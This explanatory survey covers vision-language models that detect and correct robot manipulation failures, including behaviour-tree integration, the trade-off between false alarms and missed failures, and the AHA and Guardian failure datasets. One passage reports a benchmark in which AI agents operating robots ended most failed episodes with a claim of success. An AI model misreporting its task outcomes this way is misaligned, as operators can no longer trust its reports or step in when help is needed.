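# Vision-language models that detect, explain and correct robot failures during a task, including inside behaviour trees

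## How a robot step fails and what a vision-language model can do about it

A robot that detects and corrects failures checks, as it works, whether each step of its task had the intended result, and responds when it did not. Engineers long did this with sensors and hand-written rules. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models (VLMs) for the checking. These models take images or video together with text and produce text. Given a photograph of a workbench and the question "Is the peg in the hole?", a VLM outputs yes or no and can add a reason. It remains an open question whether a robot monitored by a VLM completes more tasks than one that simply tries again, and how many more.

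The program that moves the arm, called its policy, turns camera images and the robot's state, such as its joint angles, into motor commands. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a VLM, take an instruction in words and output robot actions. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways VLAs produce movement. OpenVLA produces actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words, while π0.5 passes visual and language features to a decoder that generates continuous motion. VLAs typically have no explicit mechanism to monitor execution or adapt when it goes off course, according to *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

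A supervisor supplies that check. It is a model, separate from the policy, that watches the robot and judges, explains or corrects its steps. The policy is often frozen, meaning its weights are no longer updated. A general-purpose model can also drive the arm itself. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Qin and colleagues report an average success rate of 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 19.3% for the best trained policy in their comparison. They also note the delay and cost of running such models, which is one reason to leave the motion to a fast policy and consult the larger model only occasionally.

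Robot policies recover poorly from failures without outside help. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, fine-tuned three VLAs and one plain imitation-learning policy for a low-cost tabletop arm and ran 320 trials. One common failure was "state mismatch", in which the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for instance by making the transport motion without having picked up the object. State mismatch occurred in 46% to 98% of failed trials, depending on the policy. The weakest policy recovered from 1 of 31 failure events and the strongest from 8 of 26. On inserting a pen into a holder, the task most similar to putting a peg in a hole, the four policies together recovered from 5 of 17 failure events. These counts are small and come from one imprecise arm, and better hardware would probably fail less often.

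### Four failures with one peg

Suppose a robot has to put a peg into a hole in a block. Its plan is to grasp the peg and then insert it, and someone could check the outcome of each step.

If a small cube already sits in the hole where a robot must place an object, the plan lacks a step, and better motor control will not help. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) covers this case. Before the robot moved, the VLM GPT-4o received the plan and images of the scene. It flagged the placing step as likely to fail and identified the missing requirement, that the hole be empty. A planner then added a step to remove the cube. In an earlier, simulated version, *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees* (Ahmad, Styrud and Krueger, 2024), one obstacle was too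 large for the gripper, so the model proposed a new "push" skill as a template that a person had to complete.

Now the hole is free, but the gripper closes just beside the peg and picks up nothing. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes such failures mostly to misalignments of less than a centimetre or to a wrist rolled to the wrong angle.

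The robot may also grasp the peg securely but release it too early, leaving it on top of the block. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments with a YuMi robot, the VLM compared the scene with the expected result, "inside", and reported a failed placement. A camera gives the VLM little evidence for this judgment. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench*, a test of how well VLMs judge robot attempts, that a seated peg and an unseated one may differ by a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

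Finally, a person slides the block aside while the arm is on its way, and the peg comes down on the bare table. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) included similar disturbances in half of its robot trial episodes, with someone shifting an object during execution or swapping it for a wrong one.

The blocked hole is a planning failure because the intended action was wrong before the robot moved. The missed grasp and the peg on the rim are execution failures because the intended action was right but did not succeed. The moved block also counts as an execution failure, since the plan was sound when the arm started moving, although the repair may well involve a new plan. Pacaud and colleagues list five planning failures (wrong object, wrong target place or state, wrong order, missing subtask, contradictory subtasks). Their simulated execution failures are a gripper that does not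 close, an imprecise grasp or push, a wrong final placement and a wrong object. "Wrong object" is on both lists because a plan can name the wrong cup, or an arm can pick up the wrong cup under a correct plan. *I-FailSense* (2025) instead separates control errors from actions that do not match the instruction. An empty gripper after a grasp looks like a failure whatever the instruction was, whereas a gripper holding the red cup is a failure only if the instruction asked for a different one.

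For a supervisor, the practical difference between planning and execution failures lies in the evidence. Pacaud and colleagues write the two checks as

VLM_plan(I_start, T, P) → {0, 1}

VLM_exec(I_start, I_end, T, P_i) → {0, 1}

where T is the instruction, P the whole plan, P_i the current step, and I_start and I_end the images before and after. One image and the plan can expose the cube in the hole. To find the peg on the rim, the model needs to see what the step changed.

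### The supervision loop

Supervision follows a fixed order. A trigger determines when the supervisor checks a step. The supervisor then judges the step, explains any failure, chooses a response, and checks whether the response worked.

The timing of a check limits what the supervisor can find. Qin and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after a step. A check beforehand can only accept, reject or rank proposed actions. Only a check during the step can stop the motion, for example when a peg is already descending towards a block that has moved. A check afterwards can use the full record, so it has the best basis for an explanation. *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, has a monitor that checks a running skill at regular intervals and labels it as in progress, successful or failed. A "failed" label interrupts the skill and starts a recovery agent.

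Judging whether a step failed and explaining why are separate tasks, even when one model does both. Ahmad and colleagues first check whether something is wrong, then identify the skill and unmet condition responsible, then decide what to change. If nothing is wrong, they skip the last two steps to save computation. REFLECT, a 2023 system, passes its explanation of a failure to a planner that writes the correction.

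The possible responses differ in how much they change:

| Response | What it could mean for the peg |
|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the arm before it presses the peg against the cube |
| Retry | Run the same grasp again |
| Corrective motion | Move the gripper slightly to the left, then close it |
| Recovery skill | Push the cube out of the way, or stand a toppled peg upright |
| Replan | Put "clear the hole" before "insert the peg" |
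| Ask a person | Report an unknown object in the hole and wait |

A retry runs the same step again, while a correction adds words, actions or a changed plan meant to fix the failure. A retry may succeed because the policy receives new camera images on the second attempt. It is a poor choice for the peg on the rim, because the gripper is now empty and the robot must grasp the peg again before inserting it. One grasping system in the survey by Qin and colleagues retries only if the gripper is empty and otherwise stops or asks for clarification. They also note that recovery in all these systems is limited to the actions that the system provides.

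The check on whether a recovery worked is easy to leave out. *Recova* (2026) uses a separate VLM query to check whether the recovery has restored the scene. It uses one earlier query to determine whether the task is complete, and another to determine whether to intervene, whether the scene is intact and what recovery to attempt. Without the final check, a robot could resume its task in a scene that the recovery attempt had made worse.

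### Behaviour trees

Some researchers place these checks inside a behaviour tree, a tree-shaped program that chooses the robot's next action. Game developers created behaviour trees to control computer characters, and roboticists adopted them because programmers can build, test and reuse each branch separately. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) gives the standard account. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down the branches at a steady rate. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it returns success, failure or running to its parent.

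The leaves do the work. An action node commands the robot and reports "running" until it finishes. A condition node checks whether a statement about the world is true and answers at once with success or failure. The nodes above them route the ticks. A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed, so it succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback also goes from left to right but stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running, and it fails only if every child fails. Five nodes are enough for inserting the peg:

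```
Fallback
├── Condition: is the peg in the hole?
└── Sequence
    ├── Condition: is the peg in the gripper?
    └── Action: insert the peg
```

On the first tick the peg is not in the hole, so the fallback moves on to the sequence. The gripper holds the peg, so the insertion starts and its "running" status passes up to the root. If someone takes the peg out of the gripper, the second condition fails on the next tick, so the insertion receives no more ticks and the arm stops. The same condition fails after a missed grasp. A larger tree would replace that condition with a small branch that grasps the peg whenever it is not in the gripper.

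The other failures expose gaps in the tree. No node checks for an obstacle, so the arm will try to insert the peg even if a cube is in the hole. Ahmad and colleagues have a VLM propose the missing condition. If the peg is on the rim, the insertion may report success merely because the arm completed its movement, and the root receives that report before any node checks the hole again. The remedy is to check the action's postcondition before accepting its report. A postcondition is what should hold after an action ends, whereas a precondition, such as the peg being in the gripper, must hold before it starts.

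A behaviour tree can retry a failed step using a decorator, a node that has one child and changes how that child runs or what it reports. The retry decorator runs a failing child again up to a set number of times. The documentation of ROS, a widely used family of robot software, gives an example that allows three attempts at opening a door.

Whether the tree reacts to the person who interferes depends on the type of sequence node it uses. *Multimodal Behavior Tree Generation* (Battistini, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes BehaviorTree.CPP as the standard engine for the current version of ROS. In that library, the ordinary sequence does not tick earlier children again while a later one is running (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*), so the tree would check the gripper once and not again during the insertion. Its reactive sequence ticks its children from the first onwards every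 time (Colledanchise and Faconti, 2023), but such constant re-checking suits a fast sensor better than a VLM. On a data-centre chip, the model of Pacaud and colleagues takes 4.3 seconds per check when it writes out its reasoning and 0.68 seconds when it gives only the answer.

### Two ways for a supervisor to be wrong

A missed failure is a failed step that the supervisor judges successful. A false alarm is a successful step that it judges failed. Invented counts for 100 steps show how the two combine:

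| | Judged successful | Judged failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step succeeded | 72 | 8 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Step failed | 8 (missed failures) | 12 | 20 |

The supervisor is right 84 times out of 100, but a program that always answered "success" would be right 80 times. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. The supervisor scores (72/80 + 12/20) / 2 = 0.75, while the program that always answers "success" scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, which have different consequences. After a missed failure the robot carries on with an empty gripper, while after a false alarm it may undo a step that had worked.

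### History: from hand-written monitors to VLMs

Execution monitoring is much older than VLMs; *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (2023) cites a survey of it from 2005. For a long time, people wrote both the checks and the repairs. In the assembly system of *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014), the user specified the error conditions and recovery sequences, and the controller executed them. *Taking Recoveries to Task* (2020) describes a monitor with rules for resuming at the failed step, or at the next one if the recovery had already done the failed step's work. When the developers had not foreseen an error, the monitor exited the task and logged the possible causes.

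In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-written check with a VLM. They fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Flamingo to answer questions of the form "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" from short video clips. For the robot data, people labelled more than 100,000 demonstrations of a real arm inserting and removing gears of three sizes. An attempt counted as successful if the model judged the first clip unsuccessful and the last one successful.

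The VLM reached a balanced accuracy of 94% to 96% on insertion, below the 98% to 99% of image classifiers that engineers had tuned separately for each gear. Both figures overstate accuracy because the test set included the training episodes. A more informative test used a camera position absent from training, where the VLM scored 90% to 91% on insertion while the classifiers fell to between 51% and 78%. The VLM did worse on removal, scoring 82% to 87% from the usual camera position.

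Du and colleagues wanted a detector for training and evaluating robots, and did not use it to correct a robot during a task. They thought the model's computing demands would make it difficult to run live, and found that it needed fine-tuning on examples from the setting at hand. By 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues could test general-purpose VLMs as judges with no robot training.

### What each kind of study can show

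Theoretical analysis can show how accurate a supervisor and how effective its corrections must be for checking a step to be worthwhile, but not whether any real supervisor meets those conditions. Researchers can count a supervisor's missed failures and false alarms by testing it on recorded attempts with known outcomes, as Du and colleagues did. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but no robot acts on the verdict, so they cannot show a gain in task success. Tests during execution can also show whether the verdict arrives while the arm can still change course.

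Robot trials with and without a supervisor can show that the complete system finishes more tasks, but the cause often remains unclear because the supervised robot also gets more attempts. Pacaud and colleagues, for example, allow up to three retries after a detected failure and compare the result with a policy that has no verifier to trigger retries. Their comparison of several verifiers under the same retry limit is better evidence of how much the quality of a verifier's judgements matters. To measure what correction adds to retrying, researchers need to test the same policy in comparable scenes with an equal number of attempts, giving the correction to only one group.

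## Theory: when checking and correcting a step can raise success

A supervisor that triggers a second attempt can repair a failed step, but it can also spoil one that had worked. Whether it raises success overall depends on how often each happens.

### One check and one further attempt

Suppose the supervisor checks a step once, at its end, and the robot responds once to a verdict of "failed". Five quantities then determine the result:

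- s: the share of steps that succeed at the first attempt
- d: the share of failed steps that the supervisor catches
- f: the false-alarm rate among successful steps
- r: the chance that the second attempt works after a caught failure
- h: the chance that acting on a false alarm undoes the success

False alarms hit a share s·f of all steps, and the robot's response ruins s·f·h. The supervisor catches (1 − s)·d failures, and the second attempt repairs (1 − s)·d·r. The success rate therefore becomes

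s′ = s − s·f·h + (1 − s)·d·r

and checking helps only if (1 − s)·d·r is greater than s·f·h. The values below are illustrative and come from no experiment: d = 0.7, f = 0.2, r = 0.6 and h = 0.3.

| | Step that succeeds at 0.50 | Step that succeeds at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost, s·f·h | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Failures repaired, (1 − s)·d·r | 0.210 | 0.042 |
| Success afterwards | 0.680 | 0.888 |

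The same supervisor helps the weaker policy a good deal but slightly harms the stronger one, which has few failures to correct and many successes that a false alarm could undo. With these values, checking raises success only if the step's success rate is below 0.875. For a step at 0.90, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 16% for checking to help, and for a step at 0.99, below 1.4%. Better policies need better supervisors, or at least ones that intervene less readily. Conformal prediction, which sets an alarm threshold from past runs, is one way to limit false alarms. It also helps to choose a response that is less likely to disrupt the task. For example, taking another photograph cannot knock a peg out of its hole, so h is zero and a false alarm only wastes time.

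Pacaud and colleagues observed this loss when they used a VLM without training it on robot failures. Its poor verdicts lowered the policy's success in undisturbed episodes.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, give an equation of the same form for corrections that a person writes and the robot applies to a frozen policy's actions:

gain = p·ρ − (1 − p)·β

Here p is the policy's failure rate, ρ is the chance that the corrected run succeeds when the uncorrected one failed, and β is the chance that it fails when the uncorrected one succeeded. The gain is recovered failures minus broken successes. Substituting p = 1 − s, ρ = d·r and β = f·h gives the formula above. One correction, applied to all 50 runs of a simulated microwave task, recovered 5 of 9 failures but broke 8 of 41 successes. Repeating only the failed runs would have shown the five recoveries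 but none of the losses, because β can be measured only on runs that succeeded without correction.

The break-even condition can also be written in terms of precision, the share of flagged steps that failed. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, shows that flagging raises success only if precision exceeds h/(r + h), which is one third for the values used here. The supervisor's precision is 0.78 on the step with a success rate of 0.50 and 0.28 on the step with a success rate of 0.90. Hegde's experiment used an old, weak language model on school mathematics problems. The detector's flags were right 88% of the time, but a retry repaired only 12.3% of the wrong answers. Better detection cannot achieve much when r is that low, and even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have recovered only an estimated 66 of 1,319 questions.

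The formula also separates the benefit of correction from that of plain retrying. Let r₀ be the chance that a plain retry repairs a caught failure and r₁ the chance that a corrected attempt does. If false alarms do equal harm in both cases, correction raises the success rate by (1 − s)·d·(r₁ − r₀) over plain retrying. Suppose that r₀ is 0.4 and r₁ is 0.6 for the step with s = 0.50. Of the total gain of 18 percentage points, 11 would come from trying again and 7 from the correction. A trial that compares the supervised robot with one that gets a single attempt would measure only the combined gain of 18 points.

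### When failures repeat

If attempts were independent, a plain retry would succeed as often as a first attempt, so r₀ would equal s. But attempts often aren't independent. For example, a policy that always succeeds from half of the starting positions and never from the other half succeeds 50% of the time, and no number of retries will raise that figure.

The effect can be large in language models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that one model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

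A robot's failed attempt also changes the scene. It may knock a peg over or nudge it into an easier position. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) used the logs of a robot that practised without routine resets to compare attempts made straight after a failure at the same task with attempts from a fresh start. At all 10 points where the robot might have asked a person to reset the scene, the estimated success rate was at least 5 percentage points higher for carrying on. The sample is small and comes from one set of tasks, but it shows that a failure need not make the next attempt worse.

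When a robot fails the same way each time, correcting it can help even though retrying doesn't. For example, a policy that always stops two centimetres short gains nothing from another identical attempt, but the correction "move further forward" could fix every run. Kwon and colleagues explicitly assume this kind of repetition, because one correction can serve every episode of a task only if an error of similar size and timing recurs each time.

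### Tasks with many steps

If a task consists of n independent steps, each with success rate s, and fails when any step fails, its success rate is sⁿ. Over ten steps, the fall from 0.90 to 0.888 in the example lowers task success from 0.349 to 0.305. The rise from 0.50 to 0.68 increases task success from 0.001 to 0.021, a large relative gain, but the robot still fails about 98% of the time. Small improvements to a step also have a larger effect over a long task. If the false-alarm rate for the step at 0.90 were 4% instead of 20%, checking would raise the step's success to 0.931 and the ten-step task's success from 0.349 to 0.49.

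The multiplication treats a missed failure as no worse than having no supervisor, since the step had failed anyway. In a real task, the robot may then do further damage because the scene is not as the plan assumes. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a system in which a VLM gives commands to a VLA and a success detector determines when to move on. The researchers corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's verdicts. Performance did not suffer at 10%. At the higher rates, false reports of completion reduced performance severely, probably because the VLM went on to the next command, while false alarms reduced it only moderately. However, the corrupted verdicts were independent, so a correct verdict usually came soon after a false alarm. A real detector may make the same mistake for many checks in a row.

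A task can also fail even when every checked step succeeds. *RUIBench* (2026) tests the software interfaces through which AI agents such as Claude Code operate robots. Its automatic checks on grasping and placing matched 88.6% of 149 human-verified labels. When the agent was not told about failed actions, 87.5% of failed episodes ended with a claim of success. Telling the agent reduced this share to 81.2%, and automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but the retries did not raise task success.

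### What behaviour-tree theory proves

A behaviour tree can return to an earlier step whenever its conditions require it, so sⁿ underestimates its chance of success. Under certain assumptions, such a tree provably reaches its goal within a fixed time.

Colledanchise and Ögren describe the robot and its surroundings by a state x, and a function rᵢ(x) gives the report of each node i. They call a subtree "finite time successful" if, from every starting state in some region, it reaches success within a time limit τ and does not leave the region before then. A sequence of two such subtrees is also finite time successful, and its time limit is the sum of theirs, as long as the second does not undo what the first achieved. For example, a robot that opens a door and then drives through must not bump the door shut on the way.

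Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, extend the argument to whole trees. They divide the possible states into operating regions Ω₁ to Ω_N, one for each action. Take the peg tree with an added branch that grasps the peg, an extension that designers call backchaining:

| Region | True state | What the tree does |
|---|---|---|
| Ω₁ | Peg neither in the gripper nor in the hole | Grasps the peg |
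| Ω₂ | Peg in the gripper but not in the hole | Inserts the peg |
| Goal | Peg in the hole | Returns success |

The theorem requires that each action never move the state to a lower-numbered region and that it take the state out of the action's own region within time τ. Each change of region then leads to a higher-numbered region or to the goal. There can be at most N such changes, so the robot reaches the goal within Nτ, or 2τ for the peg.

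A companion result covers failures such as dropped objects. If each transition goes backwards with probability 1 − p, and p is greater than zero, the tree still eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. With N regions, the expected number of transitions is at most N/pᴺ. For ten regions and p = 0.9, this bound is about 29, whereas a robot with one attempt per step would complete the task only 35% of the time. The tree recovers because its conditions detect the dropped peg and send the robot back to the grasp. The theorem does not cover a policy that can never succeed from some position, since such a policy does not leave its region in time.

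### Where a false condition breaks the proof

The theory above assumes that a node's report is a function of the true state. A VLM answers from an image, and its answer can be wrong. Suppose the gripper has closed beside the peg, but the VLM answers "yes" to "Is the peg in the gripper?". The tree then starts the insertion while the true state is still in Ω₁. This violates the lemma, used in the proof, that action i runs whenever the state is in Ωᵢ. The theorem's conditions for Ω₁ cover only grasping, so nothing ensures that the state leaves Ω₁ during insertion, and the arm may keep lowering an empty gripper onto the block.

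If the VLM wrongly answers "no" to "Is the peg in the gripper?", the tree would start another grasp, open the gripper and perhaps drop the peg, undoing earlier progress. If it wrongly answers "yes" to "Is the peg in the hole?", the tree returns success and stops before reaching the goal.

One could instead define the regions by the VLM's answers. If the same state always produced the same answer, the theorem could apply again. But it would prove only that the robot reaches a state in which the VLM answers "yes", and the peg might still be on the rim in that state.

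More general results do not remove the problem. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) allows the tree to cycle and to run actions outside the states from which they are known to work. It still defines reports by the true state, and it offers no guarantee outside those states without further knowledge, for example that a cycle must end. Colledanchise and Ögren's book also analyses trees whose conditions succeed with known probabilities. This gives the probability that a tree returns success, whether or not the task has actually succeeded. The analysis further assumes that a condition gives the same answer for as long as its parent node runs, but a VLM queried repeatedly may change its answer.

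Other researchers have changed the condition node. In *Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees*, Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale (2020) note that ordinary conditions work only if the robot can observe what is being checked. They add a third value, "unknown", which triggers an action to find out, such as holding a grasped object up to the camera. This would help with a VLM that signals when it is uncertain, but a confident wrong answer would still be accepted. *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) addresses a related flaw. An ordinary condition returns "failure" both when the statement is false and when the check itself breaks down. If a broken sensor makes the check for nearby danger fail, the robot carries on as if it were safe. A VLM query that times out could have the same effect.

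A program outside the tree can also monitor its conditions. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) includes a rule that compares the battery level a condition reads with the actual charge. A condition such as "Is the peg in the hole?" rarely has a second, more reliable reading to compare with, and if it did, the tree could use that reading directly.

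### Retrying until a noisy condition returns success

RetryUntilSuccessful, the retry decorator in the ROS documentation, stops at the first report of success, so errors in a condition inside the loop can end the retries too early or cause unnecessary ones. *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026) uses this decorator in behaviour trees for a smoothie-making robot. Each action is followed by a condition such as "is the strawberry in the blender", which a VLM checks using images taken before and after the action. The tree tries the action and condition up to three times, then notifies a member of staff if every attempt fails.

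Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability s, whatever happened before, and that the VLM's errors are independent too. An attempt both succeeds and passes the check with probability a = s·(1 − f). It passes the check, rightly or wrongly, with probability q = a + (1 − s)·(1 − d). The chance that the node returns success within N attempts and the success is real is

(a/q)·(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

Iyengar derived this formula for language models whose answers go through an imperfect verifier. With s = 0.5, d = 0.7 and f = 0.2 as before, the loop behaves as follows:

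| Attempts allowed | Returns success, truly | Returns success, falsely | Returns failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

More attempts produce more real successes, but only up to a ceiling of a/q, here 0.73. They also turn reported failures into false successes, so nobody comes to help when a person otherwise would have. Only a better check or a better policy raises the ceiling. For a step that succeeds 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.96.

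The VLM's errors are probably not independent. If a peg on the rim looks seated from the camera's position, it will probably look seated the next time. Asking the VLM several times and taking the majority answer may not help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong results by a larger factor than that of right ones.

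A persistent false alarm has the opposite effect. If the strawberry is already in the blender but the VLM keeps answering "no", the robot tries to add another until its attempts run out. Setting the number of attempts to −1 in the ROS node removes the limit, so the loop would continue for as long as the VLM repeated its mistake.

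## Tests on recorded attempts: models trained to detect failures

Training a VLM on examples of robots failing can reduce a supervisor's missed failures and false alarms. Such examples are scarce because people mostly record robots to teach them, so they record successes. In RH20T, a large dataset of remote-controlled manipulation, Navasardyan and colleagues counted 838 usable failures among 12,625 attempts. Pacaud and colleagues point out that running a policy until it fails is slow and can be unsafe, while staging failures by hand takes a lot of work and yields little variety.

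The usual solution is to turn a successful demonstration into a failure. A program can change the robot's motion in a simulator, or change the instruction or images that go with a real recording. Either way, the program can label the failure automatically because it made the change.

### Spoiling the motion: FailGen and AHA

Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2025), in *AHA*, work they first posted in 2024, used this approach to build what they describe as the first large dataset of robot failures. Their program, FailGen, generates the failures, and AHA is the VLM they trained on them. FailGen works in RLBench, a simulator with many ready-made tasks. RLBench represents each demonstration as a series of keyframes, which are the main positions the gripper passes through, and FailGen treats the stretch between two consecutive keyframes as one step. It can spoil a demonstration in seven ways:

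| Failure | What FailGen changes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the gripper command, so the gripper never closes on the object |
| Slip | Releases the gripper shortly after it closes |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe to one side, up or down |
| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper to the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | Prevents a turn that the step requires |
| Wrong order | Runs keyframes out of sequence, such as carrying a cube to a drawer before opening it |
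| Wrong object | Applies the motion meant for one object to another |

FailGen tries each kind of failure at each keyframe and uses RLBench's own success check to find the combinations that make the task fail. The check is needed because a robot may still pick up the object when its gripper is slightly shifted. FailGen saves the failing combinations in configuration files, from which it can generate failures in bulk. Templates supply a description of each step and a sentence explaining what went wrong.

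Each training example consists of a picture, a question and an answer. The picture is a grid with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe, in time order, with white patches in place of missing frames. The question names the current step and asks for a yes or no on whether it succeeded, and for a reason if it did not. A typical reason is that the gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle. Duan and colleagues produced about 49,000 examples from 79 tasks.

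They then fine-tuned an open VLM of the LLaVA-v1.5 type, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as its language model. They froze the image encoder and trained the language model and the layers that connect the two. To preserve the model's general knowledge, they also trained it on 665,000 ordinary conversations about images and 100,000 examples of locating objects. This largely worked, as AHA scored about 1.5 points below LLaVA on general visual questions.

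Duan and colleagues tested AHA on 11,000 examples from ten RLBench tasks that it had not seen, on 130 examples from a different simulator, ManiSkill, and on recordings of a real arm from RoboFail, the dataset released with REFLECT. The shares of correct yes-or-no answers were:

| Model | New RLBench tasks | ManiSkill | RoboFail |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5, 13B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
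| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| AHA, 13B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The paper's main result is that AHA beat the next best model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, by 10.3%. This figure is in percentage points, averaged over three test sets and four measures. On the one measure that scores the yes-or-no answer, the average lead is 6.4 points. The lead is largest, at about 17 points, on two measures of how closely an explanation resembles the reference text. When another language model judged whether the explanation and the reference meant the same thing, the lead was only about 1 point. Part of the lead probably comes from familiar phrasing, because AHA was trained on FailGen's template sentences and FailGen also produced two of the three test sets.

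Duan and colleagues describe all three test sets behind the yes-or-no scores as failure datasets and give no separate false-alarm rate. LLaVA's near-zero scores suggest that the correct answer was almost always "no", unless LLaVA often gave no usable answer. If "no" was almost always correct, a program that always gave that answer would score close to 1.00, so AHA's perfect score on ManiSkill would be weak evidence that it can tell failure from success.

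AHA's scores on ManiSkill rose as Duan and colleagues increased the number of training examples of failures from 3,000 to 60,000. But they acknowledge that its explanations stay close to the kinds of failure it trained on.

### Real images and faulty plans: Guardian

Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on failure examples that included real images and faulty plans, both of which AHA's examples lacked. They built their dataset, GuardianFail-36k, from 52 RLBench tasks and BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by a real arm in household scenes. It has more than 36,000 examples, balanced between successes and failures. In the paper's original version, about 31,000 were for training and the rest for validation and testing.

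To create planning failures, they had a language model subtly alter correct plans, or used simple rules to remove steps or make them contradict each other. To create execution failures in RLBench, they altered the robot's motion, much as FailGen does.

The researchers could not alter the motion in a real recording, so they created failed attempts in two other ways. One was to keep the images and change the instruction, either by having a language model rewrite it or by using a rule to swap a preposition. For instance, a recording of a robot putting a spoon in a pot could become a failed attempt to put it next to the pot. The other was to keep the instruction and use the "before" image as the "after" image too, as if the robot had achieved nothing. They also got about 20% more successful examples by running demonstrations backwards, so that "open drawer" became "close drawer".

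To see whether the constructed failures were realistic, they ran an existing policy, 3D-LOTUS++, on 92 RLBench tasks and labelled three failed episodes from each. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their dataset. This supports their choice of categories, but a constructed failure can belong to the right category and still look different from a real one.

Guardian also learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, a VLM, wrote the example explanations from the images, the positions of the objects and the true reason for the failure. These explanations averaged 118 tokens. Guardian is the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took about six hours on four data-centre chips.

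They tested Guardian on new RLBench tasks, new BridgeData V2 scenes and three real-robot datasets that played no part in its training. One was RoboFail. Another was RoboVQA, an existing set of questions about long robot tasks. They made the third, UR5-Fail, by running 3D-LOTUS++ on a UR5 arm with three cameras and labelling the outcome of each step by hand. The table gives accuracy, averaged over planning and execution, for different training data:

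| Failure data used in training | RLBench | BridgeData V2 | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| RLBench only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| BridgeData V2 only | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on one source raised accuracy on that source by 17 points but had little effect on accuracy on the other. It also lowered accuracy on some outside datasets, such as RoboVQA, where accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66 after training on RLBench alone. Training on both sources raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points on each of the three outside datasets. Varied training data therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the combined dataset was also larger. Other VLMs improved when Pacaud and colleagues trained them on the same data, so the benefit does not depend on InternVL3.

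The execution failures in UR5-Fail arose naturally, but Pacaud and colleagues made its planning failures with the same procedure they used for the training data. Half of the test therefore measures how well Guardian recognises the kind of constructed failure it was trained on.

How the model receives its images strongly affected its accuracy on execution failures. AHA gets a single grid of small pictures, whereas Guardian encodes each camera image separately and at higher resolution. With several cameras, accuracy was 0.83 for separate images and 0.74 for a grid. With a single camera, separate images gave 0.72. Accuracy on planning failures barely changed, as expected, because checking a plan uses only one front-view image.

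The written reasoning helped less. It raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83 on execution and from 0.78 to 0.84 on planning. A third version learned from the reasoning examples but gave its verdict directly when tested. It scored 0.81 on execution and 0.83 on planning, which kept most of the benefit for planning, and it was as fast as the version trained without reasoning.

On execution, Guardian correctly judged 91% of successes and 76% of failures, a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. These rates give f = 0.09 and d = 0.76 in the formula from the theory section. With r = 0.6 and h = 0.3, as in the example there, a supervisor with Guardian's rates would raise success on any step that succeeds less than about 94% of the time at the first attempt, up from 87.5% in the example. This assumes the rates hold on a new robot, but they come from four test sets combined, two of which contain failures constructed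 like those in training.

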